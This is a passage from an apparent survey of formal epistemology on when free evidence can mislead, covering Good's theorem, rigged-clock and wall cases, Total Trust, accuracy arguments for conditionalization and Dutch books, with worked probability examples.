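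The hypoxic pilot is such a person, and her evidence satisfies Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person's evidence does so when each set of credences it might support is a weighted average of what those credences would become if she learned that they were the supported ones and the other sets of credences she leaves open. The pilot's credence of 0.7 that the altitude is safe would become 0.8 if she learned that it was the supported one, and the alternative she leaves open is 0.6. Her 0.7 is the equally weighted average of the two, and the same weights work for her other credences. The sycophants' case fails this test. If Sybil is the rational one, the evidence supports a credence of 0.1 that she is. This would become 1 if she learned that hers were the supported credences, and the alternative is Phan's 0.9. No weighted average of 1 and 0.9 is as low as 0.1.

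Another argument for Total Trust appeals to accuracy. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when she expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They count a measure as reasonable if, roughly, everyone who uses it expects her own estimate to be more accurate than any other particular number. The argument depends on there being a wide range of legitimate measures. Expecting the expert to be more accurate on only one measure would not guarantee even the simplest form of Trust. This is true even of the popular Brier score, which squares the distance between a credence and the truth.

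We usually defer to others only on some questions. We might trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain as 60% half the time, 0% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. She is always right when she says 0% or 100%, but when she says 60%, it rains only half the time. Reflection would require us to adopt her 60%, which is too high. Total Trust is weaker. The probability of rain is 2/3 given that she says at least 60%, and 1/3 given that she says at most 60%, so we can still trust her about rain although her figures are not perfectly calibrated. This holds even if she has no doubts about her own credences.

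Total Trust, like Trust, implies positive access. Dorst and colleagues leave open what feature of evidence, or of objective chance, could guarantee positive access. Until someone explains this, a defender of the clock can fairly say that Dorst and colleagues have described what evidence would have to be like to deserve complete deference, but have not shown that our evidence is like that.

Their theorems also assume finitely many worlds. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, shows that such results do not generally carry over to infinite frames, which we would need to model a clock hand that moves smoothly. He also describes two sources of evidence that both satisfy positive access and nesting, but a person should expect to make better decisions with the *less* informative one. This helps the critics of nesting, since part of its appeal was that it seemed to ensure better-informed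 people decide better.

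## When free evidence is expected to mislead

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person has no reason to turn down free evidence before making a decision. Evidence is free if getting it takes no money, time or opportunity, and if looking does not affect anything the decision depends on. Good assumed that the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, and that she updates by conditionalization, so that her new probabilities are her earlier ones conditional on what she has learned. His proof also relies on a less obvious assumption, that she can tell exactly what she has learned. If she can't, she may know in advance that free evidence will lead her to choose badly.

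### Good's theorem

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a horse race. A woman can bet a dollar at even odds on a horse she thinks is 50% likely to win, so the bet has an expected value of 0. A tipster offers her a free forecast. Suppose he predicts a win half the time, and the horse is 70% likely to win if he does and 30% likely if he doesn't. If she listens, she will bet only when he predicts a win, and the bet will then be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 dollars on average. This happens half the time, so listening is worth 20 cents. If the forecast were useless, she could ignore it and lose nothing.

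The proof generalises this reasoning. Suppose that exactly one of several claims is true, and that looking will tell her which.

1. If she decides without looking, she has to choose one option for all the cases. Its expected value is the sum of what it contributes in each case.
2. If she looks first, she can choose the best option for each case separately. In every case, this contributes at least as much as the option she would have chosen without looking.
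3. The sum over all the cases is therefore at least as large if she looks.

In symbols, let *V*(*a*, *e*) be what option *a* contributes to expected value in the case where she learns *e*. Then Σₑ maxₐ *V*(*a*, *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *V*(*a*, *e*).

Ahmed and Salow compare Good's proof to an argument about tax policy. A government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income after tax can do at least as well by choosing the best tax system for each state as by choosing one system for the whole country. This holds only if everyone lives in exactly one state. Good's proof similarly requires the possible bodies of evidence to form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true whatever the world is like. The proof weights each body of evidence by the probability that it is true, which is correct only if the agent learns it whenever it is true.

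The unmarked clock violates this condition. If a viewer can see the hand's position only to within one step, "the hand is between 51 and 53" is true at three positions, but it is her total evidence only when the hand is at 52. At 53, her total evidence is that the hand is between 52 and 54. Both claims are true at 52 and 53, so they cannot belong to the same partition.

### A rigged clock

Salow considers someone who would like to believe that she is popular, whether or not she is. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that she is popular. She asks a friend who knows the answer to set the hand of an unmarked clock to 53 if she is, and otherwise to toss a coin to decide between 52 and 54. When she looks at the clock, she can rule out only positions more than one step from the hand.

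| Position of the hand | Probability beforehand | Is she popular? | What her evidence leaves open | Evidential probability that she is popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1/4 | no | 52, 53 | 2/3 |
| 53 | 1/2 | yes | 52, 53, 54 | 1/2 |
| 54 | 1/4 | no | 53, 54 | 2/3 |

At 52, for example, she rules out 54. Position 53 was twice as probable as 52 beforehand, so its probability rises to 2/3. Looking can therefore raise the probability that she is popular but cannot lower it. The probability was 1/2 before she looked, and afterwards it averages (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 2/3) = 7/12.

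Suppose someone offers her a bet that costs 0.6 dollars and pays 1 dollar if she is popular. If she decides without looking, she will decline, because the bet has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If she looks and is popular, her probability that she is popular stays at 1/2 and she declines. If she looks and is unpopular, it rises to 2/3, so she accepts and loses 0.6. Looking therefore changes the expected value of the offer from 0 to −0.3.

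She knows all this before she looks, but she cannot correct for it afterwards because she cannot tell which evidence she has. When the hand is at 52, she could work out that she is unpopular if she knew that her evidence left open only 52 and 53. But she can't rule out that the hand is at 53, where her evidence would leave open all three positions.

### Biased evidence and harmful evidence

Evidence that favours a claim on average need not lead to worse decisions. Suppose that if she is popular, her friend paints a white wall red, and otherwise her friend leaves it white and shines a red light on it. On the externalist description, if she is popular, she sees that the wall is red, and her evidence makes it certain that she is popular. If she is unpopular, she learns nothing and the probability stays at 1/2. The average probability is 0.75, so the wall is more biased than the clock. But she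 accepts the bet only if she is popular, in which case she gains 0.4, so looking has an expected value of 0.2, the same as being told whether she is popular.

Salow then combines two sources of this kind. The woman can recognise a real bird call when she hears one, but cannot rule out that a good bird flute is a bird. If she is popular, the friend arranges a red wall and a real bird call. If she is unpopular, he tosses a coin to decide which of the two to replace with an illusion.

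```
white wall,  ------->  red wall,   <-------  red wall,
real bird              real bird             bird flute
(unpopular)            (popular)             (unpopular)
```

If she is popular, she rules out both illusions, and her evidence makes it certain that she is popular. If the wall is white and the bird is real, hearing the bird rules out the flute. That removes one of the two ways of being unpopular, and the probability that she is popular rises to 2/3. The same happens if the wall is red and the friend uses the flute. The probability rises in every case, so she always accepts the bet. Before looking, she thought accepting was worth −0.1, so looking leaves her 0.1 worse off on average. Positive access holds throughout, so defending the KK principle would not remove the problem.

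One formula explains the difference between these cases. Looking makes her accept the bet when her new evidence supports "I am popular" to at least 0.6. The expected value of looking is therefore P(she accepts) × (P(she is popular | she accepts) − 0.6), where 0.6 is the price of the bet.

| What she looks at | Average probability that she is popular after looking | Probability that she accepts | Chance that she is popular, given that she accepts | Expected value of looking |
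|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged clock | 7/12 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Rigged wall | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wall and bird call | 5/6 | 1 | 1/2 | −0.1 |

### Salow's argument for access

People sometimes try to arrange to get evidence for what they want to believe. Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that this does not bias her evidence if she accounts for how she chose the books. A juror who hears only the prosecution should expect incriminating facts, and should become more confident of guilt only if those facts are stronger than she expected. Similarly, someone who asks a friend to speak up only if she is popular will learn from his silence that she isn't.

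Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the expected support for the claim is higher after the inquiry than before it. He excludes methods that exploit bad reasoning, such as printing the arguments against a claim in Comic Sans. He also excludes forgetting, and actions that are themselves evidence, such as smoking, which is evidence that one will get lung cancer. Under these restrictions, even a rule about when to stop doesn't bias an inquiry. Suppose someone who hopes to show that a coin favours heads tosses it until there are more heads than tails. If she stops after 50 heads and 49 tails, the result will normally support the view that the coin is fair.

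His general result is that biased inquiry is possible only if positive or negative access can fail. This is because, if her later evidence will be true and will satisfy both principles, the bodies of evidence she might receive form a partition. Her present probability for any claim is then the average of its probabilities on each body of evidence, weighted by how likely she is to receive that evidence, so the expected change in her probability is zero.

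Conversely, any failure of access involves either two possibilities arranged like the red wall's or three arranged like the rigged clock's. Suppose a person knows she is in one of these possibilities and is about to receive the evidence that goes with it. If a friend has made sure that she is popular only in the good case (for the wall) or only in the middle position (for the clock), the expected probability that she is popular rises. This holds whatever the prior probabilities of the possibilities, as long as none is zero.

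The result assumes finitely many bodies of evidence and no uncertainty about what each one supports, so it does not cover the hypoxic pilot. It also does not rely on Reflection. Salow compares expected support before the inquiry with expected support after it, so the fact that Reflection already fails for a person's present evidence is not enough to dismiss the result.

Salow finds it absurd that anyone could reassure herself by looking at a wall or clock that she had asked a friend to rig, and he concludes that access holds. This seems most absurd with the wall, because she knows beforehand that it will look red. But an externalist can answer that this intuition assumes that her evidence is only how the wall looks, which externalists deny. The combined case puts more pressure on externalists, because there they must say that following her evidence is certain to make her more confident and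 leads her to accept a bet that she now rejects.

Salow admits that his conclusion is radical and that some will prefer to infer that biased inquiry is possible. He also suspects that access could sometimes fail, provided that rational people had to be certain that it would not fail for them, now or later. They could then never plan an inquiry that exploited its failure. He tries to develop this idea in his elusive externalism.

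### Refusing to look

If the usual description of the clock is right, it is sensible not to look at it. Ahmed and Salow show that this can be so even when no friend has rigged the clock. Suppose an ordinary unmarked clock has 60 positions, and a viewer can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. ODD pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN pays a dollar if it is at an even number. If she doesn't look, each bet has a probability of 1/2 of winning, so she buys neither. If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she leaves open (52, 53 and 54) are even, so she buys EVEN. If she looks when it is at 52, two of the three are odd, so she buys ODD. Wherever the hand is, she buys the losing bet, so she is certain to lose 60 cents if she looks.

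Ahmed and Salow do not insist that anyone's eyesight works this way. They argue that "look before you leap, if looking is free" seems too obvious to need defending, and that it cannot be that obvious if it depends on a disputed theory of perception.

One objection is that the viewer cannot act on her new probabilities if she doesn't know what they are. In an ancient example, a dog chasing its prey comes to three paths, smells nothing on the first two and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally given what it believes, although it presumably has no beliefs about its own beliefs. A weaker version is harder to answer. When the viewer buys EVEN, she has not ruled out positions at which she would buy ODD instead. If she noticed which bet she preferred, she could work out that it would lose.

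Ahmed and Salow avoid this problem by changing the example. Suppose she sees odd-numbered positions for slightly longer, which lets her identify them exactly, but she can't tell that she sees them for longer. If the hand is odd, she is certain that it is. If it is even, she is 2/3 confident that it is odd. She buys ODD either way, so she learns nothing by noticing her preference. She has a 50% chance of winning 40 cents and a 50% chance of losing 60, so looking still costs her 10 cents on average.

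Another objection is that a real viewer would be more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours. If the hand were at 52 and she assigned 0.8 to 52 and 0.1 to each neighbour, she would buy EVEN and win. Ahmed and Salow reply that the problem remains if she assigns more than 1/4 to each neighbour. Their combined probability is then more than 1/2, and if each bet is offered at some price between 1/2 and that total, she will buy only the losing one.

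They replace Good's advice with a weaker principle, Conditionality: make your action depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. This doesn't require learning the answer. Someone betting on a coin could program a computer to choose her bet according to what the coin is made of, even if she never finds out. She cannot expect to do worse this way, because she can always tell the computer to make the same bet whatever the answer is. Looking at the clock is different because there is no question that it is sure to answer completely for the person looking.

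The theorem can also fail for a reason unrelated to access. Some people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. If such a person learned that the 89% outcome had not occurred, she might switch to the gamble. She may want to avoid this information because it would lead her to make a choice she now rejects. Expected utility theory forbids these preferences, but Ahmed and Salow point out that several rival theories allow them.

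Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, proposes looking but sticking to the plan that seemed best beforehand. More evidence never removes a plan, and declining no matter what one sees is always an option, so a resolute person cannot expect to lose by looking. Ye's principle also covers a choice between two free sources, whereas Good's theorem implies only that either is at least as good as nothing. But in Salow's cases, being resolute would require the woman, after looking at the wall and hearing the bird, to decline a bet that she knew her evidence favoured. Evidence keeps its value for her only because she doesn't always act on the probabilities it supports.

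### Evidence without a change of mind

An externalist might say that the rigged clock gives the woman evidence that she is popular, but that she would be unreasonable to become more confident that she is. She cannot tell that she has received this evidence, and people who raise their confidence in such cases may generally be bad at following their evidence. Looking at the clock would then be a silly way to gain self-confidence, even though access fails.

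Salow devised the case of the wall and the bird call partly to answer this. Whatever happens in it, she knows afterwards that her evidence supports "I am popular" more strongly than it did before, and to at least 2/3. It is hard to see how she could know this and reasonably keep her credence at 1/2. But she knew before looking that the support would rise, so she learns nothing new when she finds that it has. Someone who thinks she should stay at 1/2 can give this as the reason, although they would have to replace conditionalization with another updating rule.

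### Denying the descriptions

One could instead say that arranging the experiment changes what she can learn from it. Perhaps people can ordinarily learn that a wall is red by looking, but not when they have told a friend to light it misleadingly if they are unpopular. Salow replies that if she is extremely unlikely to be unpopular, her situation resembles that of anyone who looks at a wall without checking the lights. The ordinary case is also already biased, because on the externalist's description, looking at a wall can give someone conclusive evidence that it is the colour it appears to be, but can never give her evidence that it isn't.

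Salow gives a more natural example of the same kind, similar to one of Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's. A man waiting in a café for an old school friend sees several strangers who look vaguely familiar, and is not sure whether any of them is her. When the friend arrives, he recognises her at once. Seeing the friend seems to give him conclusive evidence, while seeing a stranger seems to leave the matter open. Salow accepts this, but only because the man didn't know beforehand that he would recognise her. If he had known, he could have inferred from a merely vague sense of familiarity that the person was a stranger. Salow's dentist once relied on the same kind of inference when he told Salow that he would know if he needed more treatment, which made mild pain evidence that he didn't need it.

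For the clock, Salow uses Stalnaker's proposal that the viewer's evidence depends on her best guess of the hand's position. When the hand is at 52, she may guess 51. If she knows that her guesses are never wrong by two steps, she can rule out 53 and conclude that she is unpopular. Looking at the rigged clock could then give her the news she hoped to avoid.

### Das on externalism and the value of information

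*The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) argues from externalism and conditionalization that free evidence is not always worth using. Its example has the same structure as the wall and bird call. Someone is about to look at and smell a wall. She is 99% confident that it is red sandalwood, 0.5% confident that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and 0.5% confident that it is red but made of ordinary wood scented with sandalwood perfume. Each sense gives her conclusive evidence when it works. Her credence that the wall is red sandalwood therefore rises to 1 if it is, and to about 0.995 if it isn't.

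She must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 0.9925. Before entering the room she prefers the certain payment, because the bet is worth only 0.99. She knows that she will prefer the bet once she is inside, whatever the wall is like. So she should decide before she enters. The expected loss from waiting is only 0.0025, but it arises in an ordinary case, where she has two fallible senses and knows they won't both fail.

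Das calls an updating plan biased only if it is certain to raise a person's credence in some claim. This definition is stricter than Salow's, and neither the rigged clock nor the single wall meets it for the claim that she is popular. Das proves that any plan that meets it and yields coherent credences will lead to worse decisions in some possible choice. This explains why a single wall can be biased in Salow's sense without doing any harm.

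Internalists can avoid the example by limiting evidence to how things look and smell. Das objects that we can be wrong even about our sensations. A man who expects scalding water may briefly mistake an ice-cold sensation for a hot one, and be unable to tell that he lacks the evidence he seems to have. Das also thinks that the internalist view leads to scepticism. A baby that sees a hand for the first time has no earlier experience to draw on, so to avoid scepticism the internalist would have to say that the baby could dismiss illusions before it had any evidence against them. But an internalist may accept that some illusions are improbable from the start. In *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, Schwarz thinks it is poorly motivated to claim that we need externalist evidence to block scepticism, and that there is a much better response.

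### When evidence keeps its value

Transparent evidence is always worth having if it is free, but transparency is more than the theorem needs. The economist John Geanakoplos found a weaker set of conditions in work that he first circulated in 1989. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, was studying people who make errors in processing information, but the mathematics also applies to people who process limited evidence perfectly. Free evidence keeps its value for every prior and every decision if three conditions hold:

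- All of the evidence is true.
- It satisfies positive access.
- It is nested, so that no two bodies of evidence she might receive overlap only partly.

If the first two conditions hold but the third fails, the evidence will be harmful for some prior and some decision. The single-wall case satisfies all three conditions. The rigged clock fails the second and third. The case of the wall and bird call fails only the third, because the two illusions leave open overlapping sets of worlds.

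These conditions also guarantee Trust, the rule that one should be at least *t* confident of a claim given that the evidence supports it to at least *t*. Dorst worked out which single-prior frames satisfy Trust, then discovered that Geanakoplos had shown that evidence keeps its value in the same frames. He regards this coincidence as support for Trust. The woman's bet helps to explain the coincidence. She will accept if her later evidence supports "I am popular" to at least 0.6, and she can expect to gain only if the chance that she is popular, given that much support, is more than 0.6. If Trust holds for her later evidence, this chance is never below 0.6. If Trust fails, someone can design a bet that she will accept when she should expect to lose.

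Dorst applies the idea to present evidence too. Someone who is unsure what her evidence supports should prefer doing whatever it recommends to simply picking an option, if she could follow the recommendation without mistakes or other drawbacks. In frames without a single prior, Trust does not guarantee this, and she needs Dorst and colleagues' Total Trust.

For evidence with a single prior, the disagreement between Das and Dorst is about nesting. Dorst's reply to the two paintings would also apply to the sandalwood wall. He would divide "red and sandalwood" into further possibilities, so that seeing the colour rules out some of them. Das asks us to imagine that the woman has already experienced a perfect simulation of how the wall will look and smell. When she then sees a red wall made of ordinary wood, she learns that it is red, but she can't tell from the experience which kind of red sandalwood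 wall to rule out. Das's argument seems right, and it makes Dorst's extra possibilities look as if they were added to save the theorem.

Looking can also harm the woman with the friend when, for all she knows, both sources are fake. Suppose the probability is 0.5 that she is popular, 0.2 that only the wall is fake, 0.2 that only the bird is fake, and 0.1 that both are fake. If both are fake, she learns nothing and declines the bet. Otherwise, the probability that she is popular is at least 5/7, so she accepts. Looking therefore has an expected value of (0.5 × 0.4) − (0.4 × 0.6) = −0.04.

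This version has the weakness that Ahmed and Salow had to remove from their clock. When both are fake, she declines but leaves open cases in which she would accept, so she could learn that she had been fooled by noticing her own choice. Geanakoplos proves that evidence can keep its value even without positive access for people whose evidence always establishes which option they are choosing. Although the rigged clock cannot harm such a person, the original wall and bird call still can, because she accepts the bet in every case and learns nothing from noticing that she does. An externalist who wants to maintain that free evidence is always worth using therefore has to find fault with conditionalization.

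## How to update when one cannot tell what one has learned

In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an influential argument that conditionalization has the best expected accuracy of all the ways to respond to evidence. But if the usual description of the rigged clock is right, a woman who conditionalizes after looking at it can expect to end up further from the truth than if she had ignored it. Some philosophers conclude that she needs a different rule, while others keep conditionalization and look for a mistake in the argument against it.

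### The accuracy argument

The argument needs a measure of inaccuracy, such as the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a credence and the truth. A credence of 0.7 has an error of 0.3² = 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. Someone who is 0.7 confident therefore expects an error of (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. She expects a larger error from any other credence. For example, the expected error is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, and 0.3 for a credence of 1. Philosophers call measures with this feature strictly proper, and the argument works for all of them.

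Suppose that exactly one of several claims is true, and that a person will learn which. A plan assigns a set of credences to each claim she might learn. As in Good's proof about free evidence, she can choose the best response to each claim separately. If a claim *e* is true, she will learn it, so the relevant probabilities for choosing her response to *e* are her present ones conditional on *e*. Because the measure of error is strictly proper, adopting those probabilities as her credences minimizes expected error, so the best plan is to conditionalize.

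Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that the argument makes two assumptions: that the claims she might learn form a partition, and that she is certain that whatever she learns will be true. Together they mean that she is certain, of each claim she might learn, that she will learn it if and only if it is true. This is a demanding condition, because someone who turns on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could also be raining there without her hearing about it. Restricting what she learns to facts about her own experience may not help, since she might not notice the reporter's accent, although it is part of her experience, and small children presumably learn things before they have any concept of experience.

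The rigged clock, which the woman can read only to within one step, violates the first assumption.

| Position of the hand | Probability beforehand | Is she popular? | Her credence that she is, if she conditionalizes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1/4 | no | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 53 | 1/2 | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 54 | 1/4 | no | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The expected error of conditionalizing is (1/4 × 4/9) + (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 4/9) = 25/72, or about 0.347. If she ignores the clock and stays at 1/2, her expected error is 0.25.

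### Conditioning on having learned something

Even when the claims a person might learn overlap, she will learn exactly one of them as her strongest new information, so claims of the form "the strongest thing I learned was *e*" form a partition. Schoenfield applies the proof to these claims instead, and concludes that the most accurate plan on learning *e* is to condition on *having learned* *e*. Matthias Hild had already defended this rule in 1998. The rule gives the same results as conditionalization whenever a person is certain that she will learn *e* if and only if *e* is true.

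*Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) shows the appeal of the rule with an example that resembles the Monty Hall problem. Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups, and you guess cup 2. She then lifts one of the other two cups, always an empty one. If you condition only on "the ball is not under cup 1", your credence that it is under cup 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the same happens if you condition only on "the ball is not under cup 3". You would therefore know beforehand that your credence was going to rise, whichever cup Bonnie lifted. If you condition instead on having learned that cup 1 is empty, your credence stays at 1/3, because if the ball was under cup 2, Bonnie was equally likely to lift cup 1 or cup 3.

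You can easily tell which cup Bonnie lifted, but the woman looking at the clock can't tell exactly what she has learned. "The hand is between 51 and 53" is the strongest thing she learns only when the hand is at 52. If she conditions on having learned this as her strongest evidence, she becomes certain that the hand is at 52 and that she is unpopular. The rule therefore has an expected error of 0, but only because it makes her certain of a position she cannot see. Schwarz objects that someone in her situation could not reliably update this way.

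Schoenfield shows that the problem is general. Whatever facts determine which credences are rational for a person, the plan that maximizes expected accuracy always makes her certain of them. So if rational updating maximizes expected accuracy, a rational person is certain of these facts exactly when they obtain, which is even more than luminosity requires. Schoenfield does not argue that rational updating maximizes expected accuracy, and notes that people who reject luminosity can take her result as a reason to deny that it does.

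Aaron Bronfman considered a similar rule in 2014 and rejected it, because he thinks we should compare only rules that a person can competently carry out. Schoenfield raises two problems for this restriction:

- People can be wrong about their abilities. A mother may reasonably believe that whatever she sees, she will be certain that her child is the best player on the team. If only the rules she believes she can carry out are candidates, she ought to be certain of this even when she can see that the child is mediocre.
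- Conditionalization is already an ideal. It requires certainty about everything that *e* entails, which real people cannot manage. The new rule also just performs an operation on *e*, by putting "I learned that" in front of it.

The second point is fair if something in the person reliably registers *e*. But if the woman could reliably respond differently at 52 and 53, her eyesight would be better than it is in the example. This is a problem for ordinary conditionalization too, since it also prescribes different credences at 52 and 53.

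### Rules that nobody can be sure of following

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, call a rule followable if someone who plans to follow it can be sure of ending up with the credences it prescribes. They show that only trivial rules are followable on the unmarked clock. The viewer might mistakenly adopt the credences that a rule prescribes for a neighbouring position. A followable rule must therefore prescribe the same credences at neighbouring positions, and so at every position on the dial. If updating rules had to be followable, she could not learn anything by looking.

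The demand for followable rules therefore presupposes luminosity. To be sure of responding correctly to a condition, a person must respond to it whenever it obtains and never when it doesn't. If Williamson is right, almost no condition allows this. Isaacs and Russell drop this demand and ask how accurate a person can expect to be if she *plans* to follow a rule, taking her likely mistakes into account.

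In their model of the clock, the viewer is equally likely to guess the hand's actual position or either of its neighbours, and she adopts whatever credences her plan assigns to the position she guesses. They prove that on an ordinary unmarked clock, the best plan is to conditionalize. Applied to the rigged clock, their model gives the figures in the last column:

| Plan | Expected error if she carries it out perfectly | Expected error if she relies on a guess |
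|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditionalize on *e* | 0.347 | 0.194 |
| Condition on having learned *e* | 0 | 0.5 |

She does better by trying to conditionalize and sometimes failing than by always succeeding. When the hand is at 52, she sometimes guesses 51. She could not make that guess if she were popular, so her credence in being popular falls to 0. Her average credence after looking is 1/2, so looking at the clock no longer biases her towards the news she wants. But an externalist who thinks that the hand's position determines her evidence must say that she is mistaken when she guesses 51, since her evidence still supports a credence of 2/3. The model therefore supports aiming to conditionalize, but only because she sometimes fails.

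Planning to conditionalize isn't always best. Isaacs and Russell show this with a version of the café example, in which a man is waiting for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. He always recognises the friend, but when he sees a stranger he guesses, and half the time he guesses wrong. On the externalist description, his evidence makes it certain that the person is the friend if the friend has come in, and leaves his credence at 1/2 if a stranger has. If he plans to conditionalize, he will be certain of a falsehood a quarter of the time, and his expected error will be 0.3125, which is higher than if he ignored what he saw.

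The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is the friend when it is the friend, and to be certain that it is a stranger when it is a stranger. His guess of "friend" is right two thirds of the time, and his guess of "stranger" is always right. The plan's expected error is only 1/6. It makes him less certain in the good case than in the bad case, which is the reverse of what his evidence supports on the externalist's account.

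Gallow reaches similar results but keeps the idea that experience teaches a person something definite. He compares this person to someone with shaky hands who sees a number from 1 to 4 on a screen and tries to press the matching button in a ring of four. Each button gives her a different set of credences, and she sometimes hits a neighbouring button without noticing. Although she can't control which button she hits, she can choose beforehand which credences each one gives her.

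Suppose that the four numbers are equally likely, and that she hits the right button 80% of the time and each neighbour 10% of the time. After hitting button 2, she should be 80% confident that the screen showed 2, and 10% confident of each neighbouring number. She can be certain only that it did not show 4. In general, for each thing experience might have taught her, she should work out how likely it is that experience taught her that, given that she has updated as if she learned *e*. Her new credence in any claim *p* is then the average of her old credences in *p* conditional on experience having taught her each of these things, weighted by these probabilities.

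If she is sure that she won't make a mistake, this is the same as conditioning on having learned *e*. Otherwise, it can leave her certain of nothing new. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light might become 70% confident that it is blue, 20% that it is violet and 10% that it is green. This resembles Richard Jeffrey's earlier proposal for learning without certainty. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) also generalises conditionalization, but does so because a person who learns that a claim is true may change her mind about what makes it true.

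Under Gallow's rule, a person's present credence always equals the average of the credences she expects to have afterwards, so she can't rig an inquiry in favour of a claim. She needs an opinion about how often she makes each mistake, but she doesn't have to know which button she pressed. This requires much less than luminosity, since she can form such an opinion from her past performance.

Gallow has no advice for someone who might end up with credences she did not plan to have in *any* case. Isaacs and Russell describe a person so emotionally invested in his brother's application to a music school that he becomes certain his brother will get in whenever he aims for a credence of at least 0.8. If he aims for a middling credence, he ends up at 0.5. His brother then wins a competition whose winners get in 90% of the time. Accuracy alone does not settle how someone like him should update, because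 the answer depends on which strictly proper measure of accuracy is used. He should aim high by the Brier score, since certainty has an expected error of 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. But by the logarithmic score he should aim for a middling credence, since certainty in a falsehood gets an infinite penalty.

### Keeping conditionalization

Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just As Planned*, tries to reconcile externalism with conditionalization in another way. The accuracy argument shows that a plan is best beforehand, then assumes that a rational person will carry it out. But there must be some limit on which plans a person is required to carry out, because the best plan of all is to be certain of every truth, and failing to do this isn't irrational.

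Schoenfield's rule follows if the required plans have the form "if I learn *e*, I will have these credences". Zendejas Medina prefers plans of the form "if *e* is true, I will have these credences", and holds that a person has to carry out such a plan only when she has learned *e*. When the hand is at 52, the woman has learned that it is at 52 or 53, but she has not learned that this is what she learned. Given that the hand is at 52 or 53, the best credence that she is popular is 2/3, with an expected error of 2/9. She should therefore conditionalize.

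This explains why she can reasonably conditionalize once she has looked, but before looking, she would prefer to ignore the clock. Each of her plans is best for its own condition, but the conditions overlap, and her expected error is still 0.347 even if she carries out all the plans perfectly.

Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, agrees that the usual argument against externalists relies on assumptions they reject, but thinks they must give up either conditionalization or the claim that rational updating maximizes expected accuracy. If a person is confident enough that she would succeed in conditioning on having learned *e*, she will expect a closely related rule to be more accurate than conditionalization. The rigged clock shows why a small chance of failure matters little. If the woman misjudges the hand by one step 10% of the time, equally often in each direction, planning to be certain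 of its position has an expected error of only 0.075. This plan is better than ignoring the clock only if she identifies the position correctly more than two thirds of the time. An externalist can reply that her eyesight is not that good, though she might be that good at recognising what she has learned in other cases.

### Dutch books

Another argument for conditionalization, which David Lewis made famous, uses bets instead of accuracy. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable when offered, but that together guarantee her a loss. Lewis showed that someone who plans to update in any way other than conditionalization is open to a Dutch book whose bets are offered at different times. Like the accuracy argument, his assumes that she will be able to tell what she has learned.

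If she conditionalizes on the rigged clock, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can exploit her:

1. Before she looks, he offers an even bet of 30 cents that she is unpopular. Her credence is 1/2, so she regards it as fair and accepts.
2. After she looks, he offers her a bet for 60 cents that pays a dollar if she is popular.

If she is popular, she loses 30 cents on the first bet and declines the second. If she is unpopular, she wins 30 cents on the first bet, but her credence that she is popular has risen to 2/3, so she buys the second and loses 60 cents on it, which also leaves her 30 cents worse off.

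A 2018 talk at the Jowett Society, a philosophy society in Oxford, described two conditions that are necessary and sufficient for an updating plan to be immune to such Dutch books. Roughly, the plan must leave a person certain of what her evidence is, and it must not allow her to conduct a biased inquiry. Externalists have to accept that conditionalizing sometimes violates at least one of these conditions.

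Hild used a Dutch book to argue for conditioning on having learned *e*. Gallow replies that Hild, like Schoenfield, assumes that a person is certain to carry out her plan correctly. A viewer who planned to be certain of the hand's position but often misjudged it would accept bets at terrible odds. Zendejas Medina's reply also applies here, because Lewis again infers what a person should do later from what she should plan. An externalist can therefore admit that the woman will lose money without concluding that she is irrational at any particular moment.

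### When support is certain to rise

Salow uses the case of the wall and the bird call to argue against every rule that replaces conditionalization. The evidential probability that the woman is popular is certain to rise there from 1/2 to at least 2/3. A rule can stop her from exploiting this only if it sometimes forbids her to become more confident, even though she is certain that her total evidence now supports the claim more strongly. If she conditions on having learned what she did, her credence even falls to 0 when the wall is white.

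Salow measures support by the probability of a claim given *e*. Defenders of these rules can reply that this is the wrong guide to what someone should believe when she might misidentify *e*. Although the three cups seem to help them, Salow can explain that case without a new rule. "The ball is not under cup 1" by itself supports a credence of 1/2, but you should stay at 1/3 because your total evidence also includes the fact that Bonnie chose to lift cup 1. According to the externalist, the woman's total evidence includes no such fact. Anyone who tells her to stay at 1/2 must therefore accept that evidential probability does not always settle how confident she should be, even when she knows that probability is at least 2/3.

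## Justified belief and blameless belief

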